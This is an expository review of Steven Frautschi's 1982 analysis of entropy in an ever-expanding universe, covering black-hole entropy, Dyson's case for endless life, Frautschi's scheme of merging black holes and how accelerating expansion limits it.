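# Frautschi's 1982 analysis of entropy and the far future of an expanding universe

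## Heat death and black-hole entropy before 1982

In *Entropy in an Expanding Universe* (1982), Steven Frautschi asked what the second law of thermodynamics, the rule that the entropy of an isolated system never falls, implies for a universe that expands forever. He wanted to know how stars, planets and living things could arise from a nearly uniform hot gas, and which processes produce most of the universe's entropy. He also asked whether the universe will end in the "heat death" that nineteenth-century physicists predicted and, if not, whether life could go on finding usable energy. He concluded that an expanding universe never reaches the equilibrium of heat death, because its entropy grows but falls further and further behind its maximum possible value. He reached no firm answer about life, because he found a flaw in the scheme he had worked out for a civilization to get its energy from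 merging black holes. Frautschi was a particle physicist at the California Institute of Technology, known mainly for his work on the strong nuclear force, and he did much of this cosmological work at the Aspen Center for Physics in Colorado.

### Entropy and the heat death

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's large-scale state. If W arrangements fit, the entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The entropy of a gas is usually within a factor of a hundred of k times the number of particles, and Frautschi used this approximation for most of his estimates.

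Suppose a cup of tea at 350 kelvin (77 °C) stands in a closed kitchen at 293 kelvin (20 °C). When one joule of heat passes from the tea to the air, the tea's entropy falls by 1/350 joule per kelvin and the air's rises by 1/293, so the total rises by about 4 × 10^19 k. Nobody sees the heat flow back, because the arrangements in which the tea is hot again are a vanishingly small share of all those available. An engine running between the tea and the air could instead have turned up to 16 per cent of that joule into work. Energy that can do work in this way is called free energy. Once the tea and the air are equally warm, the kitchen holds the same energy as before, but the free energy from their temperature difference is gone.

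Physicists soon applied the same reasoning to the whole universe. Ćirković, in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to research on the far future of the universe, traces the idea of heat death to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1854. Heat death is the state in which entropy can rise no further and no free energy is left. The Gresham College lecture *The once and future universe* describes a weaker version that also troubled people at the time, in which entropy might rise too high for any living system to survive, even without reaching its maximum.

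The prediction of heat death treats the universe as matter in a closed box and ignores gravity. Because the box has a fixed size, its maximum entropy is fixed, and entropy that keeps rising must eventually reach it. The gas then stays at one temperature permanently. Neither assumption holds for the real universe, which expands and whose matter clumps under gravity. Nineteenth-century physicists could not work out how this changes the prediction.

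### Universes that expand forever

Cosmologists who ask whether entropy grows in an expanding universe must specify a region. They often use a comoving volume, which expands with space and so keeps the same matter. If radiation only thins out and cools as space expands, the number of photons in a comoving volume and their entropy both stay constant. Any growth of entropy in that volume therefore comes from real processes rather than from including more space.

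In the cosmology of 1982, the density of matter determined whether the universe would expand forever. The critical density separating the two outcomes is 3H²/8πG, where H is the present rate of expansion and G is the gravitational constant. This is about five or six hydrogen atoms per cubic metre. A closed universe is denser than this and eventually collapses. A critical universe has exactly this density and expands forever, ever more slowly, with distances growing as time to the power 2/3 once matter dominates. An open universe is less dense and also expands forever, but gravity becomes negligible on large scales and distances eventually grow in proportion to time.

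Frautschi considered only the open and critical cases. The evidence of the day pointed to an open universe. In *Effects of Proton Decay on the Cosmological Future*, Dicus, Letaw and colleagues (1982) cited a best estimate of 0.06 of the critical density, assuming there was not much hidden matter. Neither the open nor the critical model includes dark energy, the name for whatever drives the accelerating expansion that astronomers reported in 1998.

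### Black holes

Frautschi could use the entropy of black holes, a concept Helmholtz did not have. According to Witten (2021), the idea began in 1972, when questions from John Wheeler prompted his student Jacob Bekenstein to consider what happens to the second law when someone tosses a cup of tea into a black hole. The tea's entropy seems to disappear. To preserve the law, Bekenstein looked for a property of the hole that can only increase. He could not use mass, because a rotating hole can lose some, but he could use the area of the horizon, the surface from within which nothing escapes. In *Black Holes and Entropy* (1973), he defined a black hole's entropy in terms of this area.

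Other physicists at first dismissed the proposal, for a reason that LibreTexts' *Black Hole Thermodynamics* explains. A body that absorbs heat and emits none must be at absolute zero, and a body at absolute zero cannot have a changing entropy. Stephen Hawking removed the objection in 1974 when he calculated that black holes do radiate, faintly, as warm bodies would. His result also fixed the size of the entropy at kc³A/4Għ, where A is the horizon's area, c the speed of light and ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π. A hole that does not rotate has a radius of 2GM/c², so for a mass M the three quantities that matter for the far future are:

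- entropy: S = 4πkGM²/ħc, which grows as the square of the mass;
- temperature: T = ħc³/8πGMk, which falls as the mass grows;
- lifetime: proportional to G²M³/ħc⁴, and so to the cube of the mass.

A black hole of one solar mass has an entropy of about 10^77 k. The Sun has about 10^58 k, according to the University of Mississippi's *Black-Hole Entropy*, so turning the same matter into a black hole multiplies its entropy by 10^19. Frautschi pictured this entropy in terms of the quanta a black hole emits as it eventually gives up all its energy. Their wavelengths are comparable to the hole's radius, which is about 3 kilometres for a solar mass, so each carries very little energy and it takes around 10^76 of them to carry away a star's worth. A hole twice as heavy has twice the energy to emit and its quanta are half as energetic, so it emits four times as many, which accounts for the square of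 the mass in the entropy formula.

A solar-mass black hole has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-8 kelvin, by the formula on a Wolfram Demonstrations Project page. Today's background radiation is at 2.7 kelvin, so such a hole absorbs more than it emits and will begin to shrink only when the radiation has cooled below the hole's temperature. Evaporation then takes 10^64 years by the estimate in use around 1980. Ćirković gives 10^65, and the textbook formula, which includes a numerical factor of 5120π that the rough estimates drop, gives about 2 × 10^67. These differences are small compared with the effect of mass. A hole of 10^11 solar masses, which the core of a large galaxy might eventually form, lasts 10^33 times longer than a solar-mass one.

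Because a black hole's entropy is proportional to the square of its mass, merging black holes increases their total entropy, and much of Frautschi's article depends on this result. N separate holes of mass M, each with entropy S, have a total entropy of NS. If they merge without losing any mass, the resulting hole has mass NM and entropy N²S, which is N times the original total. Two solar-mass holes, for example, have a total entropy of 2 × 10^77 k and would form one with 4 × 10^77 k, while a hundred would go from 10^79 k to 10^81 k. Real mergers lose some mass as gravitational waves, which lowers the gain a little. The merged hole also has 1/N the temperature of the original holes and lasts N³ times as long, so merging delays the release of entropy as radiation.

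Bekenstein went on to propose a ceiling for any system at all. In the form given by University of Mississippi's *Entropy Bounds*, a system of energy E and size R can have an entropy of at most

max S = 2πkRE/ħc.

In Frautschi's rough version, the reasoning again relies on counting quanta. A given energy E yields the most entropy when it is split into as many particles as possible, but a particle confined to a region of size R cannot have much less energy than ħc/R. The number of particles, and therefore the entropy, is then at most about RE/ħc. Everyday matter is far below the bound. For a cup of tea, the bound is about 2 × 10^41 k and the actual entropy is about 7 × 10^25 k. A black hole reaches the bound exactly, since putting R = 2GM/c² and E = Mc² into it gives the black hole's entropy, 4πkGM²/ħc.

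The bound was new and disputed when Frautschi used it. He listed criticisms of Bekenstein's detailed formulation by William Unruh and Robert Wald, by Don Page, and by Jan Ambjørn and Stephen Wolfram. Page still described it as a conjecture in a later review, *The Bekenstein Bound*. The black-hole formula is much better established, and it was enough for most of Frautschi's argument.

### Dyson's case for endless thought

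Few people had written about the end of the universe as a problem in physics when Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, published *Time without end* in 1979. He complained that the existing papers were apologetic or jocular in style. He argued that life in an open universe could think forever using a finite amount of energy.

Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material, so life could move into bodies suited to the cold. He also proposed a scaling law, under which a copy of a creature built to run at half the temperature would live at half the speed and notice no difference. Each subjective moment produces a fixed amount of entropy. Dyson estimated this at 10^23 bits for a human being, based on a heat output of about 200 watts at 300 kelvin and roughly one moment of consciousness a second. The energy needed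 to produce that entropy is proportional to the temperature. Since moments also come more slowly in the cold, the power a creature uses falls as the square of its temperature, dropping to a quarter when the temperature is halved.

Cooling down and slowing down would not be enough, however. Waste heat has to leave as radiation, and Dyson showed that the most a body with a given number of electrons can radiate falls as the cube of its temperature, faster than the heat it produces. Below a certain temperature, the body can't radiate heat as fast as it produces it. For a society as complex as present humanity, with as many electrons as the Earth's biosphere, that temperature is about 10^-21 kelvin. A society that can't cool any further uses power at a steady rate and eventually exhausts a finite store of energy.

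Dyson proposed hibernation as a way around this minimum temperature. Life would be active for only a fraction g of the time but would keep radiating waste heat while it slept. If g shrinks in proportion to the temperature, average heat production falls as the cube of the temperature, as does the maximum rate at which the heat can be radiated. In Dyson's example, both the temperature and g decline with time t as t^(-3/8). Subjective time then accumulates at a rate proportional to g times the temperature, or t^(-3/4), and its total over all future time is infinite. Energy is used at a rate proportional to g times the temperature squared, or t^(-9/8), and its total is finite. Exponents between 1/3 and 1/2 also work. A society as complex as humanity would use about as much energy over all future time as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

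If each thought produces a fixed amount of entropy, infinitely many thoughts produce infinite entropy. Finite energy can produce that much because a joule released at a lower temperature carries more entropy, but only if the surroundings keep getting colder without limit. In an open universe they do, and the background radiation cools faster than Dyson's creatures need to. The biology is far less secure. Dyson conceded that no experiment could then test the scaling law, and he had no design for the cold equivalent of a nerve or a muscle. Memory was also a difficulty, since a fixed number of atoms can hold only so many digital records. He suggested storing information in quantities such as the angle between two receding stars, which one could measure to more and more digits as the universe grew, though the capacity would increase only as the logarithm of time.

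### Electrons and positrons in the very late universe

John Barrow and Frank Tipler had surveyed the same future a year before Dyson, in a 1978 *Nature* article, "Eternity is unstable". They expected a new kind of heat death. In a passage that Ćirković quotes, they described space-time growing increasingly irregular at very late times and approaching a maximum entropy that includes gravitational entropy. According to Dicus and colleagues, earlier work had suggested that universes at the critical density tend to smooth themselves out, but Barrow and Tipler showed that this fails once radiation dominates. They argued that radiation would come to dominate as black holes and protons decayed.

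Barrow and Tipler also considered what would remain after protons decay. Several theories of the late 1970s predicted this decay, on timescales of around 10^30 years, with positrons, the positively charged antiparticles of electrons, among the products. No experiment has yet seen a proton decay. The decay would leave an extremely thin gas of electrons and positrons. Chiba and Sugiyama, in *Does Positronium Form in the Universe?* (2004), describe Barrow and Tipler's condition for these particles to bind into pairs, called positronium. A particle's kinetic energy falls as the inverse square of the factor by which space has expanded, while the energy of electrical attraction between neighbours falls only as the inverse of that factor. The attraction therefore eventually exceeds the kinetic energy, and positronium forms, later annihilating into light.

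Don Page and M. R. McKee analysed this process in 1981 for a critical universe. They found that most pairs form earlier than Barrow and Tipler's condition requires, when an electron and a positron meet near a third particle that carries off the spare energy. The pairs are bound so loosely that their orbits are wider than today's observable universe. As they spiral inwards, they emit an enormous number of very low-energy photons. Page and McKee estimated that this produces at least 10^22 k of entropy for every original proton or neutron. Frautschi noted that the entropy produced this way might even be unlimited, depending on how much the emitted light breaks the pairs apart again.

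The mechanism needs a universe very close to the critical density. Dicus and colleagues calculated that in an open universe the gas thins out so fast that practically no positrons ever annihilate. Chiba and Sugiyama found that dark energy also prevents the mechanism from working if it accelerates the expansion, as a cosmological constant does, because its repulsion overcomes the attraction between the particles before they can pair up. Page and McKee also mentioned another possible source of limitless entropy in a critical universe, black holes that keep merging into ever larger ones, and Frautschi chose this source for his scheme.

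## 1982: why entropy keeps growing yet falls behind its maximum

Frautschi worked out how the entropy of an expanding universe grows and how it compares with its maximum possible value before turning to black holes as an energy source for life. He assumed the known laws of physics hold indefinitely into the past and future, and that the universe expands without limit. He also assumed that it stays roughly uniform on large scales, although he thought this might fail at late times and did not need it for many of his conclusions.

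### How order can arise while entropy rises

The young universe was a nearly uniform gas at a single temperature, much like the end state in the old picture of heat death. Frautschi argued that galaxies, stars and planets formed anyway because the universe expands, gravity acts over long distances, and some processes are too slow to keep up with the expansion.

Expansion cools the gas, and cooling changes which arrangement of matter has the most entropy. Frautschi's example was the formation of helium soon after the big bang. When four nucleons (protons or neutrons) bind into one helium nucleus, the number of free particles drops to a quarter, which lowers the entropy. Binding also releases about 7 MeV (million electronvolts) per nucleon, and this energy makes new photons, which raises the entropy. A photon at temperature T has an energy of roughly 3kT, so counting particles per nucleon,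 binding increases the total when

1/4 + 7 MeV/3kT > 1.

In this simplified model, helium, the more structured state, has more entropy than loose nucleons only when kT is below about 3 MeV, which corresponds to a temperature of 3.6 × 10^10 kelvin.

Gravity pulls uniform matter into clumps. A large enough box of gas breaks up into stars, and eventually the stars clump too. Black holes are the extreme case, since their total entropy always rises when they merge. The hot gas of the early universe therefore had as much entropy as heat and chemistry allowed, but very little of the entropy that gravity could add. The gas would have been unstable even without expansion.

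Slow processes kept the gas from reaching equilibrium as it cooled. If nuclear reactions had kept pace with the expansion, they would have turned nearly all matter into iron, which has the most tightly bound nuclei. Instead, free neutrons decayed after about a thousand seconds, and the lack of a stable nucleus with five nucleons blocked the formation of heavier elements. The gas also thinned out, and electrical repulsion kept the protons apart. This left mostly hydrogen and helium, and stars have since been burning the hydrogen.

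For life on Earth, this leftover hydrogen may matter more than gravity's own contribution to entropy. In *Gravity, entropy, and cosmology*, the philosopher of physics Wallace (2009) pointed out that a typical star takes about 10^7 years to contract from a cloud but then shines by fusion for about 10^10 years at a similar power, so fusion produces most of its entropy. Wallace compared gravity to the spark that ignites a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen but supplies little of the energy. He also estimated that matter now in stars has about 25 k less entropy per nucleon than it had some 300,000 years after the big bang. Total entropy still rose because the contracting gas radiated heat. When matter collapses into a black hole, by contrast, the black hole itself has the enormous entropy.

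### The growing gap

To compare actual entropy with its maximum, Frautschi defined a causal region, a volume whose parts can all influence one another while the universe roughly doubles its age. He took the maximum entropy, max S, to be that of a single black hole containing all the region's energy. In the early universe, when radiation dominated, the calculation goes as follows:

- The radius of the region is about ct, the distance light travels in time t.
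- The density of energy falls as t^(-2), so the energy inside, which is the density times the radius cubed, grows as t.
- A black hole's entropy is proportional to the square of its energy, so max S grows as t².

Numerically, the maximum entropy is about k(t/10^-43 s)². At t = 10^-43 seconds, the region contained one Planck mass, about 10^-5 grams, which is the smallest mass a black hole can have under quantum mechanics.

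The entropy of the radiation is roughly k times the number of particles. As the universe cools, the energy of each particle falls as t^(-1/2). The region's total energy grows as t, so the number of particles grows as t^(3/2), and S ≈ k(t/10^-43 s)^(3/2). Dividing one result by the other gives

S/max S ≈ (10^-43 s/t)^(1/2).

The actual entropy was about equal to the maximum 10^-43 seconds after the big bang, if the formulas hold that far back. At one second, the maximum was about 10^86 k and the radiation's entropy was about 10^64.5 k, some 3 × 10^21 times smaller. By 10^11 seconds, when radiation stopped dominating in Frautschi's model, the factor had grown to 10^27.

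The radiation's entropy grows in this calculation because the causal region takes in more of the universe over time. In a comoving volume, the radiation's entropy stays constant, but the gap between it and the maximum still widens. Egan (2009), in *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life*, recalculated Frautschi's maximum for a comoving volume by adding up the causal regions inside it. During the radiation era, this maximum grows in proportion to the size of the universe, as t^(1/2), so the ratio of actual to maximum entropy falls at the same rate as before.

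Once matter dominates, S/max S falls faster. In a critical universe, max S still grows as t², but each particle's energy is mostly its fixed mass. The number of particles in the region therefore grows only as t, and S/max S falls as t^(-1). In an open universe, distances eventually grow as fast as the causal region does, so the region stops taking in new matter and its entropy levels off. Matter becomes so sparse that black holes no longer provide the maximum. Frautschi used a limit proposed by Page, the entropy the region would have if all its matter suddenly turned into radiation. This is about k(RE/ħc)^(3/4) for a region of radius R and energy E. With E constant and R growing as t, the ratio falls as t^(-3/4).

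The ratio of actual entropy to max S declines except during one period, when stars and galaxies are forming black holes and actual entropy grows faster than max S. Life on Earth arose during this period, although it depends on a far smaller source of entropy. The Earth absorbs sunlight emitted at about 5000 kelvin and radiates the same energy at about 300 kelvin, so about 17 photons leave for each one that arrives.

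Frautschi cited a 1975 article by the astrophysicist David Layzer, who had developed a related idea without black holes. Layzer's *Growth of Order in the Universe* defines order as the difference between potential entropy, the largest value possible under given conditions, and actual entropy. Both can grow, and order increases if potential entropy grows faster. In his example, gas and radiation start at the same temperature in an expanding universe. At a few thousand kelvin, the hydrogen becomes neutral and almost stops exchanging energy with the radiation, after which the gas cools faster. The entropy of each stays constant, but the temperature difference could run an engine. The expansion creates the order in this example, and contraction would create order in the same way. Layzer stressed that the growth of entropy does not drive the growth of order.

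### Where the entropy comes from

Frautschi then estimated how much entropy various processes add in a comoving volume, starting about a second after the big bang. The background radiation already had an entropy of about 10^9 k per nucleon. Fusion in a star releases 7 MeV per nucleon, and by the time this energy reaches the surface, it has spread over some 5 million photons of about 1 eV each. Black holes add vastly more entropy, and each nucleon contributes more in a bigger hole.

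| Source | Nucleons in the object | Total entropy | Entropy per nucleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background radiation | – | – | 10^9 k |
| Starlight from one star | 10^57 | 5 × 10^63 k | 5 × 10^6 k |
| Black hole with the mass of a star | 10^57 | 10^76 k | 10^19 k |
| Black hole formed from a galaxy | 10^68 | 10^98 k | 10^30 k |
| Black hole formed from a supercluster of galaxies | 10^71 | 10^104 k | 10^33 k |

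The galactic figure depends on close encounters between stars, which over about 10^20 years throw some stars out of a galaxy and send others towards its centre. Dyson had estimated that 90 to 99 per cent of the matter escapes. Frautschi called his own estimate extremely uncertain, because even more might escape and other mechanisms might build large black holes sooner.

Matter that escapes the black holes can still produce entropy. If nucleons decay after about 10^31 years, the heat would keep a neutron star at about 50 kelvin and a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star like the Sun, at about 2 kelvin. The decay would add 5 × 10^10 k of entropy per nucleon in neutron stars and 10^12 k in white dwarfs. If nucleons are stable, quantum tunnelling, in which particles occasionally cross energy barriers they normally could not, would turn all nuclei into iron over about 10^1500 years. That would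 add 10^24 to 10^26 k per nucleon, still far less than a galactic black hole would add.

None of these sources lasts forever. Frautschi assumed that gravity binds nothing larger than a supercluster, which limits the size of black holes. They then evaporate into radiation with about as much entropy as they had. The leftover matter decays or turns into iron, and the entropy in the comoving volume approaches a constant. Frautschi wrote that the universe "dies" in this sense, even though it never reaches equilibrium or a constant temperature. Max S keeps rising, but the gap between it and the actual entropy can't be used, because adding much more entropy would require superclusters to merge and the expansion keeps moving them apart. He saw a possible exception if gravity binds matter on ever larger scales, which would allow the endless mergers that his scheme for life relies on.

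### Measurements since 1982

When Frautschi wrote, astronomers had only suggestive evidence for a black hole of about a million solar masses in the Milky Way, and for larger ones in quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies. Using later surveys, *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (Egan and Lineweaver, 2009) put the entropy of the observable universe at 3.1 × 10^104 k, give or take a factor of about two. Nearly all of it is in the supermassive black holes at the centres of galaxies. Black holes formed from stars have about 6 × 10^97 k. The background photons have 5 × 10^89 k, and neutrinos have a similar amount. The matter in stars has only about 10^81 k. According to *Biocosmology* (2022), the physicist Roger Penrose had earlier estimated 10^101 k by treating the Milky Way's central black hole as typical. His estimate was too low because black holes of around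 10^9 solar masses contribute the most.

These figures confirm Frautschi's ranking of black holes far above radiation. His estimate for starlight also looks reasonable. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues, 2024) puts the entropy of starlight and other later light at 2.3 × 10^87 k, or 0.4 per cent of the entropy of the background radiation. Frautschi's numbers give 0.5 per cent. The close match is partly luck, because two effects act in opposite directions. Most of the universe's hydrogen has not burned, which limits the entropy of starlight, but dust raises it by absorbing much of the light and emitting it again as many more photons of lower energy.

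Izaurieta, Quinzacara and Valdivia (2026), in *How greedy is the Universe?*, calculated how fast the universe has produced entropy at different times. Ever since the first large black holes formed, their growth has produced 10^16 to 10^17 times as much entropy as all radiation from stars and other sources. Black holes produce more because they are far colder, and a joule adds more entropy to a colder body. Dust warmed by starlight radiates at about 35 kelvin, while a black hole of 10^8 solar masses has a temperature of 6 × 10^-16 kelvin. About ten billion years ago, near the peak of both star formation and quasar activity, black holes were taking in only about three-quarters as much energy as stars were giving out.

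They also found that entropy production peaked roughly eight to ten billion years ago and has since fallen by a factor of a few. The peak came late because the entropy a black hole gains from a given amount of matter is proportional to its mass, and the most massive holes took billions of years to grow. By Frautschi's estimates, most of the entropy could still be produced in the future, but more slowly. The observable universe has about 10^80 nucleons, and its black holes have so far produced about 3 × 10^24 k per nucleon, an average of some 10^14 k a year. Frautschi's galactic black holes would add up to 10^30 k per nucleon inside them, but over 10^20 years, which averages only 10^10 k a year.

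Some physicists have suggested that the universe forms structures in whatever way produces entropy fastest. Izaurieta and colleagues tested this idea and rejected it. If 10^5 solar masses of gas collapse into a black hole, entropy rises by about 10^87 k. If the gas forms stars instead, their light adds only about 3 × 10^70 k over ten billion years, yet gas nearly always forms stars. It can collapse directly into a giant black hole only if it stays warm, because gas that cools easily will break up into stars first. Izaurieta and colleagues also calculated the fastest black-hole growth that gas could physically sustain in the first 1.5 billion years, and found that actual entropy production was between 10^-7 and 10^-4 of what that growth would have produced.

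### Is the maximum meaningful?

Frautschi calculated the maximum entropy of the early universe from hypothetical black holes that never existed. Egan objected that no process could have formed them, so the free energy calculated from them has little to do with reality. Frautschi had already explained that the pressure of the hot gas blew apart any dense lumps before they could collapse, and that any tiny black holes already present evaporated. The growing gap between actual and maximum entropy therefore shows how far the universe was from equilibrium and that the second law allowed order to develop, but not how much usable energy was available at the time.

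Other definitions of max S also have problems. One common definition limits the entropy of any sphere to that of a black hole of the same radius, but Egan showed that the radiation in a large enough part of the early universe exceeds this limit. Page's limit, which Frautschi used for the open universe, is 9 × 10^92 k for the matter and radiation now in the observable universe, well below the 3 × 10^104 k of entropy already there. It can serve as a maximum only much later, once space is colder than the black holes and they can evaporate.

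Penrose objected to the idea that the universe's maximum entropy rises. He argued that each possible state of the universe already includes its size, so expansion cannot create new states for the universe as a whole. Wallace accepted this but replied that the maximum can rise for the matter inside the universe. When expansion outruns nuclear reactions, it leaves hydrogen that could have more entropy as iron. This version of the argument avoids Egan's objection because it doesn't require early black holes, and stars do burn the hydrogen.

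### Why the early universe was so smooth

A rising maximum does not explain why the universe began so far below the entropy gravity allowed. Izaurieta and colleagues calculated that one second after the big bang, black holes of about 200,000 solar masses could have formed without any influence travelling faster than light. If all ordinary matter in the observable universe had gone into such holes, their total entropy would have been five times that of the observable universe today. Instead, matter was spread almost evenly, with variations of about one part in 100,000.

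Penrose illustrated the puzzle by comparing the big bang with a big crunch, the end of a universe that collapses again. Space is smooth one second after the bang but full of black holes one second before the crunch, after matter has had billions of years to clump. The later state has far more entropy, so a typical high-entropy beginning should look like the crunch in reverse.

The particle physicist Victor Stenger tried to solve this with an argument close to Frautschi's. He proposed that the universe began as a region of the smallest meaningful size, with as much entropy as a black hole of that size, and that expansion then opened a gap between actual and maximum entropy. Barnes (2012), in *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life*, replied that Stenger had assumed a uniform universe from the start and so had "presented the problem itself as its solution". Such a region would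 have grown only to the size of a grain of sand by now. Today's observable universe would need about 10^90 of them, all starting to expand at almost exactly the same moment.

Frautschi had claimed less than Stenger. His calculation explains why gravity could add little entropy within a single causal region at the very beginning, when the region held only one Planck mass. He did not claim to explain why regions that had never been in contact were so alike, and wrote, "At present we have no idea why the early universe was so homogeneous."

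The leading explanation for that likeness is inflation, a brief burst of accelerating expansion very early on that would have stretched a small, uniform patch to larger than the observable universe. Barnes judged the evidence for inflation impressive but circumstantial, and noted that inflation, too, needs suitable starting conditions. In a 2005 study, the physicist Max Tegmark found that at most about 0.1 per cent of randomly chosen starting points produced inflation that ended and left a universe that survived.

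## Can life last forever on black holes? The 1982 scheme and accelerating expansion

Frautschi took from Dyson a condition that life must meet to last forever: the total entropy production over all future time must be infinite, or

∫ (dS/dt) dt = ∞.

The entropy has to come from real processes within a comoving volume. Meeting this condition would not guarantee survival, since life would still have to find energy, travel to it and adapt to the cold.

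Frautschi knew of only two processes that might meet the condition: the endless merging of black holes and the endless pairing of electrons with positrons, both in a nearly critical universe.

Frautschi preferred black holes partly because they can yield more entropy and concentrate their energy in one place, while the light from electron–positron pairs spreads thinly through space. Black holes could also supply enough energy to gather matter, whereas he estimated that light from the pairs would provide less energy than a civilization would spend on towing the matter it needed. Life made of solids would always need more matter because it has to build larger bodies as it cools. A solid body of size R cannot vibrate with less energy than about ħv/R, where v is the speed of sound in it. Once kT falls below this value, every process in the body slows down exponentially, including the radiation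 of waste heat. For a body one metre across, this happens at about 10^-8 kelvin.

### How the scheme works

In Frautschi's scheme, a civilization in a critical universe tows black holes together from a growing region, which he called its empire, and merges them. Suppose the region's radius grows with time t as t^p. The density of matter falls as t^(-2), and a black hole's lifetime is proportional to the cube of its mass, so:

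- the mass of the merged hole grows as t^(3p) × t^(-2) = t^(3p-2);
- its lifetime grows as the cube of that, t^(9p-6).

The civilization does best to choose p so that the black holes' lifetime stays about equal to the age of the universe. If the lifetime is much shorter, the holes evaporate before anyone can merge them, and if it is much longer, they release too little of their energy to be useful. Matching the lifetime to the age requires 9p - 6 = 1, which gives p = 7/9 and a mass that grows as t^(1/3).

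If a solar-mass black hole lasts 10^64 years, the civilization would need a hole of 10^12 solar masses when the universe is 10^100 years old, and one of 10^13 solar masses at 10^103 years. Between those times, space would expand by a factor of 100 and the radius of the civilization's region would grow by a factor of about 215, so the region would contain ten times as much matter.

Life can capture enough energy for towing because the towing can become slower over time. The civilization has to move black holes a distance of about t^p in a time of about t, so the required speed falls as t^(p-1), or t^(-2/9). The energy of motion is proportional to the square of the speed, so as a share of the holes' total energy it falls as t^(-4/9). The share that life captures falls more slowly, as t^(-1/3), so towing uses a shrinking fraction of the captured energy. Frautschi did not explain how to tow a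 black hole, but he noted that Wood, Weaver and Nuckolls had suggested doing so on a smaller scale in 1975.

Life would inhabit a shell around the merged hole and live on its Hawking radiation. The shell's radius would grow as t^(1/3), in step with the hole's radius. The hole's temperature falls as t^(-1/3) and the background's as t^(-2/3), so the background would always be colder and could take the waste heat. A complete sphere would need material in proportion to its area, which grows as t^(2/3), but the mass in the region grows only as t^(1/3). Frautschi therefore proposed an open framework like one of Buckminster Fuller's domes, with rods that get longer but not thicker. The share of the sky around the hole that this framework covers falls as t^(-1/3), which limits how much radiation life can capture.

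The scheme then appears to meet Dyson's condition. The hole's entropy is proportional to the square of its mass, so it grows as t^(2/3), at a rate proportional to t^(-1/3). Life in the shell could produce entropy at t^(-1/3) times this rate, which is proportional to t^(-2/3). If it also hibernated, as Dyson had proposed, and was awake for a fraction of the time proportional to t^(-1/3), its average rate would be proportional to 1/t. The total entropy it produced would then grow without limit, but very slowly, by the same amount each time the universe's age increased tenfold.

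### The flaw Frautschi found

Atoms in even the coldest solid occasionally slip past one another through quantum tunnelling, so a rock flows like a liquid over about 10^65 years. Tunnelling also fuses atomic nuclei, over far longer periods. The timescales of these processes stay the same however old and cold the universe becomes.

The power needed for repairs is therefore proportional to the mass of the shell, which grows as t^(1/3). The hole radiates roughly its whole mass over the age of the universe, so its power is proportional to t^(1/3)/t, or t^(-2/3). When the universe is 1,000 times older, repairs need 10 times more power and the hole supplies 100 times less. The framework also captures a tenth of its former share of that power, so the power reaching life falls by a factor of 1,000. Keeping the shell at a fixed size would only delay the end, because repairs would need constant power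 while the supply kept falling.

Frautschi concluded that he had no workable scheme for life based on solid structures. He still hoped life could take another form, such as a dust cloud or a gas of electrons and positrons, but he left it to others to find one that could copy itself. He was also unsure that a critical universe would provide the black holes. They would have to merge on a fairly precise schedule, and a universe in which gravity binds matter on every scale might not stay uniform.

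### Could black holes keep growing on their own?

Adams and Laughlin (1997), in *A Dying Universe*, examined whether nature would supply ever-larger black holes in a flat universe, which is a critical universe if it has no dark energy. As time passes, light can cross larger regions, and gravity can begin to act on density variations across them. The mass of such a region grows in proportion to time. A region one part in 10,000 denser than average needs about a million times the universe's age when light first crosses it to become dense enough to collapse.

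If the whole region then became a black hole, its lifetime would be proportional to the cube of the time at which gravity began to act on it. Such a region at 10^100 years would contain 10^112 solar masses, and the resulting hole would last about 10^401 years. New holes would therefore form long before the old ones evaporated, and entropy production would never have to stop. But a civilization could not live well on holes this large because they would radiate far too slowly, a problem Frautschi avoided by choosing p = 7/9.

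Adams and Laughlin also doubted that whole regions would collapse. Dark matter loses energy so slowly that it tends to settle into loose clumps, perhaps with smaller black holes inside. Density variations must also stay modest, because a large one could make the universe collapse. Inflation could have made space smooth enough to prevent such a collapse for 10^100 years, but only if it had stretched the early universe by a factor of about e^130, compared with the e^61 needed to explain what astronomers see today.

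Their calculations also showed that very little dark energy would be enough to prevent all this. Even at a density 10^-40 of the present density of matter, it would start to accelerate the expansion after about 10^30 years and eventually isolate every large structure from the others.

### What accelerating expansion puts out of reach

In 1998, astronomers inferred from distant supernovae that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a form of dark energy whose density stays the same as space expands. In *Three's a Crowd*, the evidence led Ćirković and Milošević-Zdjelar to expect a final state of extremely thin matter and very high entropy.

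A universe with a cosmological constant has an event horizon, the distance beyond which light emitted now will never reach us. Egan calculated that it is 15.7 billion light years away and will level off at 16.4 billion. The observable universe extends to about 47 billion light years because we can see light that left distant galaxies long ago, when they were much closer. About 96 per cent of its volume already lies beyond the event horizon, and a spacecraft leaving today could never reach that region, even at nearly the speed of light.

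The region that supplies Frautschi's black holes could therefore not keep growing. Egan estimated that acceleration will stop the growth of structures larger than about 10^14 solar masses and that the largest black holes will reach about 10^12 solar masses. In Frautschi's scheme, a black hole of that size would serve a civilization when the universe is about 10^100 years old, but the civilization could not then collect enough matter for a larger one.

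The horizon also sets a minimum temperature for the surroundings. Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed in 1977 that such a horizon has a temperature, as a black hole's does. For a horizon at distance R, this de Sitter temperature is

T = ħc/2πkR,

or about 2 × 10^-30 kelvin for the final distance that Egan calculated. The background radiation cools towards this value and then stops. Nobody could run an engine on the horizon's radiation alone, because everything else would eventually be at the same temperature. Keeping a body colder than its surroundings would take more free energy than the body could then provide.

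A minimum temperature rules out endless life of the kind Dyson imagined, because a finite supply of energy can meet his condition only if the surroundings cool without limit. Hibernation doesn't help, since it only spreads the same energy over a longer time.

### Would life last forever without a cosmological constant?

Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, used the horizon and the minimum temperature to argue against endless life in an accelerating universe. They also argued that life could not last forever in any expanding universe, because a civilization could collect only a finite amount of energy.

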